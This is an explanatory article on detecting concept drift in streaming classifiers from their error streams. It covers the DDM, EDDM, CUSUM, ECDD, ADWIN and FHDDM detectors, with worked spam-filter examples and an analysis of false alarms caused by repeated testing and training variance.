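# Detecting concept drift from a classifier's errors, and how training variance causes false alarms

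## Concept drift and the stream of a classifier's errors

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a classifier works on, and it can make the rules the classifier learned from earlier examples out of date. It affects models that run on a continuing stream of cases, such as spam filters, card-fraud checks and monitors for machine wear. A common safeguard is a drift detector, a separate rule that tracks the classifier's mistakes as they occur and raises an alarm when they become more frequent. More frequent mistakes often mean that the data has changed, but mistakes also cluster by chance, and a classifier's accuracy varies as it continues to train, so some alarms are false.

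### From predictions to zeros and ones

In a spam filter, for example, software turns each incoming message into a list of features X: the words in it, the sender, and the number of links. The filter, which is the learner here, predicts a label Y, "junk" or "wanted". The user then supplies the true label by reading the message or throwing it out. The system records 0 if the prediction was right and 1 if it was wrong, and only afterward does the learner update itself on the message. After ten messages the record might read 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0.

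Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, call this record the error stream. Their detector takes only this stream as input, so it can monitor a decision tree or a neural network without access to its internals.

Scoring comes before the update, so each message tests a model that has never trained on it, and a single pass through the data serves for both training and testing. The error rate measured this way is called the test-then-train error, or prequential error.

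Ross and colleagues treat each entry in the error stream as the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability pₜ, the learner's true error rate at step t. Write hₜ for the learner as it stands at that step and Pₜ for the distribution that the example comes from. Then

pₜ = Pₜ(hₜ(X) ≠ Y).

The error rate at time t depends on both the data distribution Pₜ and the classifier hₜ, so it can move when the data change or when the classifier is updated. The observed errors also vary by chance, and the detector has nothing else to go on. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, a much-cited 2004 paper, Gama, Medas and colleagues justify inferring drift from these errors with a result from learning theory: on data whose distribution stays fixed, the error rate falls as examples accumulate, so a significant rise suggests that the distribution has changed. This result describes the general trend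 but doesn't guarantee that every update improves the classifier, so training variance can raise the error rate and cause a false alarm.

### Kinds of drift

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint distribution P(X,Y) of features and labels. Drift occurs between times t and u when

Pₜ(X,Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X,Y).

A stream on which this never happens is stationary, and every drift alarm on a stationary stream is false.

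*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classifies drifts by which factor changes in the joint distribution P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), the way labels depend on inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a mailing list subscriber who buys a phone and immediately loses interest in phone reviews. The reviews still look the same, but their correct label has changed from "wanted" to "junk". Not every real drift makes a learner less accurate. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a manufacturer halves the defect rate of one of its two products, and a learner that always predicts "no defect" would err less often afterwards.

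Virtual drift is a change in P(X) alone. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe a weather model trained on autumn data and then used in winter, while the relationship between conditions and weather stays the same. Virtual drift can still raise the error rate. Suppose a spam filter errs on 2% of short messages and 10% of long ones, and the share of long messages grows from 20% to 60%. The overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, although the correct label for each message is unchanged and the filter is as accurate on each kind as before.

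Real and virtual drift are easy to mix up. Khan and Sadaoui classify holiday shopping as real drift and new fraud tactics as virtual drift, which looks backwards by their own definitions. The holidays mostly change which purchases people make, while a new tactic changes which purchases are fraudulent. A detector that uses only errors cannot tell the two kinds of drift apart. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran such detectors on streams where only the inputs changed, and they raised alarms there too. Those alarms are correct by the definition used here, since the distribution did change, but an operator who cares only about real drift would call them false.

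Drifts also differ in speed. The phone purchase is an abrupt drift, because every message after it follows the new concept. In a gradual drift, examples come from both the old and new concepts for a while, with a growing share from the new one, as when one spam campaign slowly replaces another. Some authors use a third term, incremental drift, for a concept that moves through intermediate stages. An abrupt drift tends to raise the error rate in a step, whereas a slower one spreads the same rise over many examples, which makes it harder to tell from noise.

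### Four learners and two ways to adapt

Naive Bayes counts how often each feature value has occurred with each class. To classify a message, it multiplies the probabilities estimated from these counts, treating the features as independent within a class, and picks the class with the largest product. Each update adds one example to the counts, so old examples weigh as much as new ones. Online logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. After each label, it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its error on that example, so the weights depend on the order of the examples.

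A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as examples arrive in the stream. Each leaf keeps statistics on the examples that reach it, and splits once a statistical bound, Hoeffding's bound, indicates that the best feature to split on is better than the runner-up. The plain version cannot undo old splits, and *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) classes it as non-adaptive once it has converged.

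The adaptive random forest combines the votes of many Hoeffding trees, each of which trains on its own random reweighting of the stream and has its own internal drift detector. When that detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. When the detector confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one. These replacements happen while the forest is running, and an outside detector can register them only through their effect on the forest's errors.

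Passive adaptation, also called "blind", updates the learner continually without checking whether anything has changed. Active or "informed" adaptation waits for an alarm and then acts, for instance by discarding the learner and training a new one on recent data. Souza and colleagues see the passive approach's constant rate of forgetting as its main weakness, because it discards old data even when they are still good. An active system avoids this between alarms, but a false alarm can make it discard a sound model. The alarm may also be useful in itself. Ross and colleagues mention card fraud, where a change in fraudsters' behaviour may call for an investigation as well as a better model.

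Many systems both update continuously and respond to alarms. The adaptive random forest updates its trees with every example and also replaces them when an alarm is raised, so Khan and Sadaoui's label of "passive" describes only half of what it does. A Hoeffding tree that learns from every label also combines the two approaches when it is paired with a detector that can trigger a restart. A drawback of this combination is that constant updating can repair the damage from a drift before the detector has counted enough errors to raise an alarm.

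### Three ways a detector can go wrong

Suppose the spam filter handles 12,000 messages. The data change at message 5,000 and again at message 9,000, and the experimenter allows 1,000 messages to detect each change.

| Message | Event | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | Alarm | False alarm: the distribution has not changed |
| 5,000 | First drift begins | |
| 5,340 | Alarm | Detection, with a delay of 340 messages |
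| 9,000 | Second drift begins | |
| 10,000 | Still no alarm since the second drift | Missed drift |

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the data distribution has not changed. The detection delay is the number of examples between the start of a drift and the alarm. A drift counts as missed if no alarm follows within a time limit chosen by the experimenter. With a limit of 300 messages, the first drift would also count as missed.

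An alarm at message 10,600 would be harder to classify, because it comes too late to count as a detection even though the data did change. Minato and colleagues regard an alarm that arrives after the learner has recovered as uninformative about the change, which seems right for an operator who wants to know when the data changed. Other evaluators may count such an alarm differently, so false-alarm counts from two studies are comparable only if both treat late alarms the same way.

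*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that the field judges detectors by their delay and false-alarm rate, not by how useful the response to the alarm is. Those two measures do not determine how much harm a mistake does. For example, a needless restart may barely affect a learner that recovers in fifty examples but seriously set back one that needs fifty thousand.

### The need for prompt labels

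Standard error monitoring assumes that each true label arrives before the next prediction, as Minato and colleagues state explicitly. This is roughly plausible for email, though a user who never opens the junk folder never reports a wanted message that ended up there, so the 1 for that error is missing from the error stream. The assumption is less plausible for card fraud, because a cardholder may dispute a payment only weeks later. If labels run 5,000 transactions behind, even an ideal detector raises its alarm at least 5,000 transactions late. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) call this need for quick feedback the main difficulty of this whole family of methods.

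Detectors that compare only the inputs need no labels, but as Souza and colleagues point out, none of them can detect a real drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

### The test streams

An experimenter can count false alarms and missed drifts only if they know when the data changed. The simplest way to know this is to write the program that generates the data.

SEA is a synthetic stream with three numerical features, of which only two matter. The label depends on whether their sum exceeds a threshold, and the experimenter creates drift by moving the threshold. Only points whose sum lies between the old and new thresholds change label, so the error rises only modestly, by less than 21 percentage points according to Minato and colleagues.

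The drift in SINE is harsher. In the first version that Gama and colleagues describe, points below the curve y = sin(x) are positive, and after the drift the labels reverse. A learner's accuracy suddenly falls from 95% to 5%, which makes SINE an easy test of whether a detector can detect drift at all. Khan and Sadaoui use SINE streams of 40,000 examples with abrupt drifts at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and gradual versions with transitions of 1,000 examples each.

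INSECTS consists of real measurements arranged in a deliberate order. Souza and colleagues recorded mosquitoes flying through a beam of infrared light in temperature-controlled chambers. Temperature affects wing-beat frequency, which changes the features a classifier uses to identify species and sex. The researchers then arranged the recordings by temperature and left the temperature out of the data. The balanced abrupt version has 52,848 examples and five known change points. On that stream, the adaptive random forest reached 74% accuracy, against about 50% for a Hoeffding tree and 51% for naive Bayes.

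Even here, the known change points have limits. The last two are only 828 examples apart, so a detection window of 1,000 examples would run from one drift into the next. Souza and colleagues also varied the class proportions over time, so an alarm between two listed points is not necessarily false. Another version puts all 905,145 recordings in random order. Their own argument implies that this version has no drift, but their list of change points describes it as changing throughout. The argument is more reliable than the list here, because a uniform shuffle removes any drift.

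Unlike the other streams, Electricity is real and was not engineered. It holds 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales power market between 1996 and 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Habits, seasons and the market changed in those years, so drift is likely, but Gama and colleagues say they do not know whether or when it occurs. For that reason, *AIBL* (2026), which tests a memory-based learner on the same data, does not report recovery times.

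Accuracy is a poor way to judge a drift detector when the dates of the drifts are unknown. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that a predictor that repeats the last label is right 85% of the time, compared with 51% if the labels were independent, because price rises and falls come in long runs. A system that restarts at random moments can benefit from those runs. In Žliobaitė's test of a predictor that used only past labels, accuracy was higher when there were more random alarms.

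The truth about drift is also unknown in most real streams, and *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that it is often impossible to obtain from real-world processes. Researchers frequently infer drift from a drop in accuracy, but Souza and colleagues object that noisy data or a poorly fitted model can cause the same drop. In a study of false alarms, this inference is also circular, because it means counting any alarm that follows a rise in errors as genuine, whatever caused the rise.

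## How a detector turns errors into an alarm

A drift detector receives only zeros and ones, but its alarm amounts to a claim about the data. The detectors in common use get from one to the other by much the same reasoning:

1. On a stationary stream, the learner's true error rate does not rise.
2. The errors behave like independent tosses of a coin, so probability theory gives the size of the fluctuations to expect from chance.
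3. A rise in errors that is too large for chance therefore means that the data changed.

Each of these steps can fail. A learner can get worse on unchanged data, errors can cluster, and a fluctuation that is very unlikely at any one moment becomes likely over a long stream.

Gama and colleagues cite a learning-theory result that the error rate falls toward the Bayes error, the lowest rate any classifier could reach on the data. This is stronger than the first premise. Later developers assume less. For example, Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, assume only that accuracy rises or stays constant. They conclude that a drift "may be safely assumed" after a large enough fall in accuracy, but this is safe only if both premises hold.

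Independence, in the second premise, means that an error on one message doesn't change the probability of an error on the next. If it holds and the true error rate stays at p, the number of errors in n messages follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). A spam filter with p = 0.10 makes about 100 errors in 1,000 messages, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of 108 would be unremarkable, but 140 would be more than four standard deviations above the mean.

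This reasoning only supports inferring drift from errors. Ross and colleagues also assume the converse, that every drift raises the error rate, arguing that exceptions are very rare and do not harm classification. If that assumption is wrong, their detector misses some drifts, but its alarms are no less reliable.

### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in their 2004 paper, keeps a running error rate over all the examples since the last restart. After i examples, pᵢ is the fraction that the learner got wrong, and its standard deviation is

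sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. On a stationary stream the sum pᵢ + sᵢ should therefore fall and then level off. DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ, and after each new example it checks two conditions:

- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2·sₘᵢₙ
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3·sₘᵢₙ

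When the drift condition holds, the system trains a new learner on the examples received since the warning and clears the stored minimum. Multipliers larger than 2 and 3 would make DDM less sensitive.

Suppose the spam filter has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 messages. Then p = 0.10 and s = √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.0095, and if this is the lowest point so far, the warning level is 0.1190 and the drift level 0.1285. Now the spammers change their methods and the filter's true error rate jumps to 0.30. If errors arrive at exactly their expected rate, the running error rate after k more messages is

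p = (100 + 0.3k)/(1,000 + k).

About 49 messages after the change, p is 0.1093 and s is 0.0096, which add up to 0.1190, so DDM gives a warning. The drift alarm comes about 103 messages after the change, when p is 0.1187. By then the filter has made about 31 errors, instead of the usual 10 or so. Real errors arrive unevenly, so the delay would vary between streams.

The true error rate has tripled in this example, but the running rate has barely moved because the average still includes the 1,000 older messages. A longer history delays the alarm further. If the filter had run for 10,000 messages at an error rate of 0.10, the same drift would take about 308 messages to trigger an alarm. The delay only triples, even though the history is ten times longer, because sₘᵢₙ also falls from 0.0095 to 0.003, so a smaller rise in the running rate triggers the alarm.

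Gama and colleagues describe the warning and drift levels as 95% and 99% confidence, using the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which they apply once there are more than 30 examples. These percentages would apply to a single comparison with a known error rate, but DDM makes a new comparison after every example, and its baseline is the lowest point in its own record, so they are not false-alarm rates. Because sᵢ is on the left of each condition and is usually close to sₘᵢₙ, the running error rate needs to rise by only about two standard deviations, not three, to set off an alarm. In the example it rose by 0.0187, or 1.97 times sₘᵢₙ.

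### DDM's first experiments

Gama and colleagues first tried DDM on eight synthetic streams with 1,000 examples of each concept. They paired it with three learners: a decision tree, a neural network, and a perceptron, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. For each pair they compared the final model's error rate with and without drift detection. Five of the streams give a fair picture of the results:

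| Stream | What changes | Perceptron, without → with | Neural network, without → with | Decision tree, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | A rule about size, colour and shape | 4.8% → 2.9% | 35.1% → 0.2% | 26.5% → 1.6% |
| SINE1 | Labels on either side of a sine curve swap | 12.6% → 11.5% | 48.9% → 1.9% | 49.0% → 8.1% |
| GAUSS | Labels of two overlapping clusters swap | 38.4% → 38.6% | 39.5% → 15.0% | 38.0% → 14.4% |
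| MIXED | Labels swap; features are numbers and yes/no values | 10.0% → 11.1% | 24.0% → 6.5% | 49.1% → 46.5% |
| CIRCLES | A circle moves and grows | 41.0% → 41.3% | 23.3% → 22.5% | 20.5% → 10.9% |

The largest gains came where the labels swapped and the learner had kept its old examples. On SINE1, for instance, a neural network or decision tree without detection ended up wrong about half the time, which is about the best a learner can do when it gives equal weight to two sets of examples with opposite labels. Removing the old examples solved most of the problem.

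Detection helped the perceptron much less. The largest improvement across the eight streams was two percentage points, and on GAUSS, MIXED and CIRCLES the perceptron did slightly worse with detection than without. On SINE1, its error rate without detection was only 12.6% after a complete reversal of the labels, so ordinary updates must have already undone most of the damage. On CIRCLES, the perceptron cannot do well even with fresher training data, because no straight line separates the inside of a circle from the outside. Gama and colleagues call DDM effective with all three learners, which overstates how much it helped the perceptron.

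The gains were uneven even for the stronger learners. The neural network barely improved on CIRCLES, where the drift is gradual, and the decision tree's accuracy on MIXED stayed close to chance. Late or missed alarms could explain both results, but final error rates do not show when DDM raised its alarms.

The researchers then used Electricity to see whether DDM could choose a good training period for a decision tree. They held back either the last day or the last week of the data as a test. For the last week, a tree trained on all the earlier data had an error rate of 23.5%, and one trained on the most recent year had 24.7%. A tree trained on the latest 3,548 examples, the period DDM chose, had 19.9%. To see how much a better choice could have lowered the error, they also trained 133 trees, dropping one more week of old data each time, and picked the one with the lowest error on the test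 week, which was 19.0%.

For the last day, DDM's tree matched the best possible choice with an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for a tree trained on the last year's data and 18.7% for one trained on all the data. A day contains only 48 half-hourly records, so these rates correspond to five, six and nine mistakes. The weekly test, with 336 records, is better evidence that DDM found a useful training period. Neither test can establish that DDM's alarms marked real changes, because the dates of any drifts in Electricity are unknown.

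### The distance between errors

*Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams* (Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh, 2014) says that DDM works well for abrupt changes but detects gradual ones poorly. Baena-García and colleagues published the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) in 2006 to try to fix this. EDDM measures the number of examples between one error and the next, which shrinks when a learner gets worse.

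Let p′ be the average distance between consecutive errors and s′ the standard deviation of the distances. EDDM stores the values from the moment when p′ + 2s′ was highest, and then tracks the ratio

R = (p′ + 2s′)/(p′ₘₐₓ + 2s′ₘₐₓ).

EDDM gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and a drift alarm when it falls below 0.90. Baena-García and colleagues chose these thresholds, and scikit-multiflow, a software library for data streams, uses them as defaults (*skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*). Moving the thresholds closer to 1 makes EDDM more sensitive.

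At an error rate of 0.10, errors are 10 messages apart on average, and at 0.30 they are 3.3 messages apart. In the spam example, if the distances between errors have exactly their expected average and spread, EDDM gives its warning after about 49 messages and its alarm after about 107, almost the same timing as DDM.

The resemblance depends on the length of the history. EDDM's thresholds are fixed proportions, which do not tighten as evidence accumulates, so after 10,000 messages at the old error rate, EDDM would take about 1,070 messages to raise the alarm, compared with 308 for DDM. Early in a stream, the fixed thresholds make EDDM too quick to raise an alarm. After only 30 errors, the average distance is uncertain by about 17%, so a 10% drop could easily be chance. Pesaranghader and colleagues note that EDDM may raise frequent alarms early in learning, although they attribute this to the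 errors being close together then.

Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual drift at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden drift, but warn that EDDM is sensitive to noise. The evidence that EDDM is better on gradual drift is mixed. Pears and colleagues report that it beat DDM on some datasets but did not significantly improve detection of gradual changes on others.

### Accumulated excess errors

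Another way to notice a lasting rise is to keep a running total of the errors beyond the expected number. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this and is much older than research on data streams: Page published it in 1954. Its total starts at g₀ = 0 and changes with each example:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ), with an alarm when gₜ > λ.

Here xₜ, the excess at step t, is the actual error (0 or 1) minus the expected error rate. The allowance δ is how much excess the user is willing to ignore, and λ is the alarm threshold. The total cannot go below zero, so a long run of correct predictions cannot offset later errors.

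For the spam filter, the expected error rate is 0.10. With δ = 0.05, each error adds 0.85 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15. Before the drift, these steps average −0.05 per message, which keeps the total near zero. After the drift, they average +0.15, so with λ = 10 the total reaches the threshold after about 67 messages.

A smaller δ makes the test more sensitive. At δ = 0.02, the same drift triggers an alarm after about 56 messages, but small random excesses also accumulate more easily, and Pesaranghader and colleagues point out that false alarms increase. With δ above 0.20, the total would tend to fall even after the error rate tripled. Lowering λ also speeds up alarms but makes false ones more likely.

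In this form CUSUM requires an expected error rate, which a user seldom knows in advance. The Page-Hinkley test estimates it from the stream. With xⱼ now standing for the raw error and x̄ⱼ for the average error up to step j, the test computes

mₜ = Σ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ − δ), summed over j = 1, …, t,

and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than λ. Subtracting the lowest value serves the same purpose as CUSUM's floor at zero. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 10, the spam example takes about 70 messages, slightly longer than with CUSUM, because the new errors also raise the average that the test subtracts. A slow drift gives this average more time to catch up, and less excess accumulates.

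Each term in the sum has to use the average at that step. Pesaranghader and colleagues print the formula with the latest average in every term, but then the differences from the average would sum to zero, and the test could never raise an alarm.

### A weighted recent average

DDM's long memory makes it slow after a long stable period. Ross and colleagues use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which each error counts for less as it gets older, and call their detector ECDD. The recent average Z is updated with each new entry X in the error stream:

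Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λXₜ.

In this formula λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not a threshold. With λ = 0.2, the newest result has a weight of 0.2, and after ten more examples its weight has fallen to about 0.02. For comparison, ECDD also keeps an ordinary average p̂ of all the errors, which reacts slowly and so stands in for the error rate before a change. It raises an alarm when

Zₜ > p̂ + L·σ, where σ = √( p̂(1 − p̂) · λ/(2 − λ) · (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) ).

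Here σ is the standard deviation of Z on a stationary stream. The last factor quickly approaches 1, so it matters only for the first few examples. The control limit L sets how many standard deviations Z may rise above the old error rate, so a higher L makes ECDD less sensitive.

For the spam filter, p̂ = 0.10 and λ = 0.2 give σ = 0.10. With L = 3.36, the alarm level is 0.436. If Z is 0.10, one error raises it to 0.28, a second in a row to 0.424, and a third to 0.539, which triggers an alarm. After the drift, Z averages 0.30, which is below the alarm level, so an alarm requires a cluster of errors. Such clusters are now much more common, since the probability that any three given messages are all misclassified has risen from 0.1% to 2.7%. But unlike with DDM, the average error rates don't give a fixed delay.

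The usual recommendation for λ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and Ross and colleagues choose 0.2. A larger λ lets Z respond sooner to a big jump in the error rate, while a smaller one averages over more examples, which helps detect a modest but lasting rise. They note that the best value depends on the error rates before and after the change, which the user rarely knows.

To choose L, the user first decides on an acceptable average run length, the expected number of examples before a false alarm. No simple formula converts this into a value of L, so Ross and colleagues ran simulations at many error rates and fitted a polynomial to the results. The detector can then calculate a new L whenever its estimate of the error rate changes. Ross and colleagues give polynomials for average run lengths of 100, 400 and 1,000 examples. At an error rate of 0.10, these produce L values of 2.15, 3.36 and 1.91 respectively.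 The last value must be wrong, because L has to be higher to make false alarms rarer. Anyone who wants a run length of 1,000 should repeat the simulation before using the printed polynomial.

### Two parts of an adaptive window

The detectors so far compare a current figure with a summary of the past. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and looks for a place to cut it so that the two parts differ. Let the older part contain n₀ results with mean μ₀ and the newer part n₁ results with mean μ₁. ADWIN signals a change when

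|μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ ε, where ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4/δ′) ).

The effective sample size m is n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁). This is half the harmonic mean of the two sizes, though Pesaranghader and colleagues call it the harmonic mean. The setting δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. Dividing it by n, the size of the whole window, gives δ′ = δ/n, which allows for the many possible places to cut.

After a signal, ADWIN drops the oldest results until no two parts of the window differ significantly. The window grows during a stable period and shrinks after a change to the part that reflects the new error rate. ADWIN uses more computation and memory than DDM. A window of n results has n − 1 possible cuts, so the practical version of ADWIN stores the results in compressed blocks and tests only some of the cuts.

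In the spam example, the cut at the moment of the drift separates 1,000 results with an error rate of 0.10 from the new results, which have an error rate of 0.30. With δ = 0.002, ε falls to 0.20, the difference between the two rates, after about 226 new messages. Raising δ to 0.05 makes ADWIN more sensitive and shortens the delay to about 167 messages.

ADWIN's condition uses the absolute difference in error rate, so a fall in the error rate can also trigger it. This may happen when a learner is improving with training. A system that restarts the learner at every signal would then discard the improved learner, unless it also checks whether the error rate rose or fell.

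The formula for ε comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, it bounds the probability that their average is more than ε away from its expected value:

Pr(|average − expected value| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The inequality does not require a normal distribution or any knowledge of the true error rate. It has to hold even for an error rate of 0.5, where chance variation is greatest, and this makes it loose for an accurate learner. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ², which for a stream of zeros and ones is p(1 − p):

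Pr(|average − expected value| > ε) ≤ 2·exp( −nε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3) ).

If a classifier's true error rate is 0.10, the rate measured over 100 messages could still be off by more than 0.20. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.00067 on the probability of this, and Bernstein's gives 0.0000057, more than a hundred times lower. A detector that uses the tighter bound can set a lower threshold for the same tolerated false-alarm probability. ADWIN's practical version does this, so it would need fewer than the 226 messages in the example.

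Pears and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality in their detector, SeqDrift2, which compares the newest block of results with a random sample of older ones. The sample keeps some results from well before the newest block, which makes a slow change easier to see. In their preliminary experiments, Bernstein's inequality gave much shorter delays than Hoeffding's, but Pesaranghader and colleagues describe Bernstein's as conservative and expect it to cause longer delays.

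The Bernstein bound that Pears and colleagues use is tighter for a reasonably accurate learner. It is tighter whenever the variance σ² is below 1/4 − ε/3, which at an error rate of 0.10 holds for every ε up to 0.48. The advantage disappears as the error rate approaches 0.5. The bound also requires an estimate of the variance, which is less reliable in small samples, so Pears and colleagues use blocks of at least 200 results.

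### Averages and windows with Hoeffding-type bounds

Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, proposed two detectors that apply such bounds to moving averages. HDDM_A compares ordinary averages, while HDDM_W gives recent results more weight, as ECDD does. The developers consider HDDM_A best for abrupt drift and recommend HDDM_W for gradual drift.

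HDDM_A and HDDM_W both have one setting for the drift alarm and another for the warning. In scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A*, the defaults are 0.001 for a drift and 0.005 for a warning. The library misleadingly calls these values "confidence", but they play the role of δ, so a larger number makes the detector more sensitive. By default, this implementation also responds to falls in the error rate, as ADWIN does, but the user can restrict it to rises. HDDM_W also has a setting for the weight on recent data, which defaults to 0.05 in *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_W*. A larger weight makes the average follow recent errors more closely.

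The Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method (FHDDM), which Pesaranghader and Viktor introduced in 2016, works with a window of fixed length n. It records correct predictions as 1 and errors as 0, the reverse of the usual error stream, and compares the current share of correct predictions, μₜ, with the highest share in any window so far, μₘₐₓ. The alarm condition is

μₘₐₓ − μₜ ≥ ε, where ε = √( (1/2n) · ln(1/δ) ).

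Pesaranghader and colleagues illustrate this with a window of 10 and δ = 0.2, which makes ε equal to 0.28. Seven of the first ten predictions are correct, so both shares start at 0.7. A drift begins after the twelfth example, and errors start to replace correct predictions in the window. At the eighteenth example, the gap between the two shares exceeds 0.28 and the detector raises an alarm. A δ of 0.2 is far too lenient for practical use, but it keeps the example short.

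With a window of 100 and δ = 0.001, ε is 0.186. The spam filter's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and if accuracy in the best earlier window was exactly 0.90, FHDDM raises its alarm after about 93 messages. With δ = 0.0000001, ε rises to 0.284, which is more than the 0.20 fall in accuracy. FHDDM then raises an alarm only if, by chance, a window before the drift was unusually good or one after it is unusually bad. A window of 500 lowers ε to 0.127 for the same δ and makes the drift detectable again, but only after about 317 messages. A longer window therefore lets FHDDM detect smaller drifts, but it takes longer to raise the alarm.

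Pesaranghader and colleagues measured these effects on SINE1 with 100,000 examples, 10% noise and four reversals of the labels. With a window of 100, reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.0000001 increased the average delay from 36.75 to 49 examples and cut the false alarms from 17 to none. At the lower δ, lengthening the window from 25 to 500 increased the delay from 38.75 to 80.25 examples. FHDDM found all four drifts at every setting, as expected when the labels reverse completely. A drift the size of the one in the spam example would be harder to detect.

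Short windows suit abrupt drifts and long ones suit gradual drifts, so the same researchers built a version called FHDDMS that runs one of each. Either window can trigger the alarm. This reduces the risk of missing a drift because the user chose the wrong length, but it also means that a chance fluctuation in either window can cause a false alarm.

An alternative is to give more weight to the newest results within a single window. The McDiarmid Drift Detection Method (MDDM), from Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, compares the current weighted accuracy with its highest value so far. Unequal weights call for a different bound, because one recent error can now move the average more than an old one. McDiarmid's inequality allows for this. If vᵢ is the share of the total weight that belongs to result i, the threshold is

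ε = √( (Σvᵢ²/2) · ln(1/δ) ).

With equal weights each vᵢ is 1/n, the sum of their squares is also 1/n, and the formula reduces to FHDDM's. The more the weights favour recent results, the larger the sum and the higher the threshold. The higher threshold offsets only part of the gain in speed. In the researchers' experiments, steeper weights still led to faster detection, but with more false alarms. Weights that grow exponentially toward the newest result often led to faster detection than weights that grow linearly, again with more false alarms.

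## False alarms that arise by chance

If a learner has stopped training and the stream never changes, its true error rate is constant. Its errors are like tosses of the same biased coin, and any alarm is false. A detector with a fixed threshold will still raise a false alarm eventually, because it keeps testing and some run of errors will cross the threshold by chance.

### Repeated testing

A three-sigma test raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations above its expected value. If the measurement is normally distributed, the false-alarm probability is 0.00135, which is low enough for a single test. But a detector runs many tests. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, point out that the probability of no false alarm in w independent tests at level α is (1 − α)ʷ. For the three-sigma test, the chance of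 at least one false alarm is about 13% after 100 tests and 74% after 1,000. Over the 12,000 messages of the spam filter's stream, a false alarm would be practically certain.

A real detector's tests are not independent, because consecutive tests share most of their data. For a given number of tests, this overlap usually lowers the probability of at least one false alarm, since two tests on nearly the same data tend to give the same result. Ackerman and colleagues write instead that overlapping windows make the problem worse. The main problem with overlap is that the formula for independent tests no longer applies, so the designer can't easily calculate the false-alarm probability.

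The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated false-alarm probability by the number of tests. On an endless stream that number has no limit, so the threshold would have to keep rising. Pears and colleagues consider the correction too conservative for overlapping tests and use a milder one in SeqDrift2, where the significance level of each test never falls below half its original value δ. This milder correction can't limit the probability of a false alarm over an endless stream, because every new block of results brings another chance of one. In their simulations with δ = 0.1, SeqDrift2 made about 1,000 tests per stream. A level of 0.05 would allow about 50 false alarms in that many tests, but SeqDrift2 raised only about one, mostly because the bound used to set its threshold is loose.

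There is little evidence on how much the Bonferroni correction helps in practice. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested a model's inputs daily for 30 simulated days and credits the correction with a large fall in false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it.

### Average run length

No fixed threshold keeps the probability of a false alarm low forever, so designers usually control the average run length, which is the average number of tests until an alarm. Without drift, the average run length for independent tests is 1/α, where α is the probability of a false alarm on each test. At three sigma, this is about 741 tests. *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter that accompanies the stream-mining software MOA, defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of this average. It also measures delay by the average run length after a change of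 a given size.

Ross and colleagues show why an operator needs to know the average number of examples between a detector's false alarms. Suppose a detector raises five alarms in 500 examples. If it raises a false alarm every 100 examples on average, five are expected even without drift. If it raises one every 5,000, only 0.1 are expected, and at least some of the five alarms are probably real.

When the average run length is 741 tests and the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance of a false alarm within 741 tests, and half of all first false alarms come within 513. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that among detectors with the same average, the wait for a false alarm can vary like the wait for heads in repeated coin tosses or can be the same every time.

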